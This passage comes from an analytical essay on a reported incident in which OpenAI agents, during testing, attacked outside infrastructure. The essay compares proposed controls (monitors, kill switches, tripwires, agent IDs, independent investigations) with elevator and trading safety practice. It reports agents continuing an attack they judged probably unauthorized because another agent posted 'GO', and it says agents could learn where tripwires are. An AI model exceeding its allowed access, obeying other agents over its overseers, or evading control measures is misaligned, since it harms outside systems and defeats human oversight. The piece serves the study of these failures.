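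The messages added a danger that trading programs do not have, because agents can give one another instructions, while those programs affect one another through orders and prices. One OpenAI agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm outside systems, but continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorization. In the published transcripts, several agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorized and joined anyway. A few recognized the same thing and refused. The transcripts came out a month after early coverage in Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and they make that claim hard to defend.

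### The reply that it was only a test

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Most of the attack came from a research prototype that the company never meant to release. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT service could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The company's monitoring program, which reads agents' written reasoning, was not running on these tests. OpenAI calculated that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

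This is a serious reply, and it makes the incident poor evidence of how often a customer's agent will attack somebody. But the figures come from the company, which already knew what had happened when it improved its monitoring. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small at this scale. By a rough calculation, it would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent started the July message board. An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the responders let the run continue.

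The elevator record gives another reason not to dismiss a failure because it happened in a test. Both the Madison Avenue accident and Knight's smaller loss in 2011 followed work outside normal operation. In New York, inspection mode is meant to keep passengers away from such work on elevators. The equivalent for AI would be to remove an agent's safeguards only where it can't reach anyone else's computers, which OpenAI mistakenly thought it had done.

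### Older controls in new forms

Many of the measures that OpenAI and others have adopted or proposed have close relatives in the three older fields.

| Measure for AI agents | Older relative | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter isolation and less access | Limits on setpoints and orders | OpenAI has built some of it |
| Pausing after a severe alert | Kill switch with agreed rules for its use | In use at OpenAI |
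| Fully automatic shutdown | Safety chain, circuit breaker | OpenAI's long-term goal |
| Reversing an agent's actions | Canceling erroneous trades | Proposed |
| An ID for each agent | Account codes in trading records | Proposed |

After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, the responders on June 27 would have needed a better reason to let the run continue, if the alert had counted as severe. But at the July average, agents would still post nearly 300 messages in those 30 minutes. OpenAI has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. RTS 6 already required such rules for trading programs that shut down after repeated trades.

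Years earlier, Bostrom had proposed a tripwire, which Grossi describes as a fake internet connection that automatically shuts down any AI that tries to use it. It works like the limit switch at the top of an elevator shaft, which stops any car that reaches it. A tripwire might have caught the agents' first attempts to get online in May. But the agents shared what they discovered about their surroundings, so unlike an elevator, they might have learned where the tripwire was.

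OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents that recognize a broken task, ask for clarification or stop. The older building, elevator and trading systems didn't need this, because they couldn't invent a new approach when a task was impossible.

*The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025), also by Kolt, proposes reversible actions and IDs for agents. IDs would help investigators most, just as the account code on every trade allowed Kirilenko and colleagues to reconstruct the flash crash. Reversal is more limited because a payment can be canceled, but copied data usually can't be recalled.

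There is little evidence yet on how well these measures work together. OpenAI's results come from rerunning its monitoring on past incidents and from the later test with ChatGPT's safeguards. Anthropic's comparison of its screening program with paid testers comes closest to a trial in ordinary use, but the company planted the dangerous commands itself, and no agent was trying to get them past the screen.

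Licensing is the least developed of the borrowed ideas. After the fatal accident, New York could suspend the license of the elevator company's owner, and the suspension stopped him from working before any court had decided who was to blame. Kolt's article instead calls for clear liability among the companies that design, run and use agents. Liability leaves these companies freer to experiment, but it usually takes effect after the harm and depends on finding out what happened.

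### What developers disclose

There was little public information about the safety of AI agents even before the breach. Kolt and Stephen Casper led a team that built the AI Agent Index, a database of 67 agents with 33 fields of information on each. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported safety evaluations by outsiders. The team relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so some companies could have tested their agents carefully without disclosing it. The figures date from April 2025, and disclosure may have improved since. But most of the developers did publish code and documentation, so secrecy about the product does not explain why they disclosed so little about safety. Elevator owners in New York, by contrast, have to file test results every year.

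OpenAI disclosed far more than this after the July breach and invited outside investigators in. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth around $400,000. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier training incidents, the safeguards and the planned remedies. It could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they say these agents were often unreliable. They acknowledge weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but stand by their conclusions.

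METR now wants deeper investigations that would trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These could take weeks or months, so METR suggests quicker reports on the basic facts first. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong asked for the kind of access that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has, required by law if companies do not offer it. Wijk and colleagues needed an invitation, whereas Singapore's banking regulator could already require such access from DBS and Citibank after a few valves closed by mistake.
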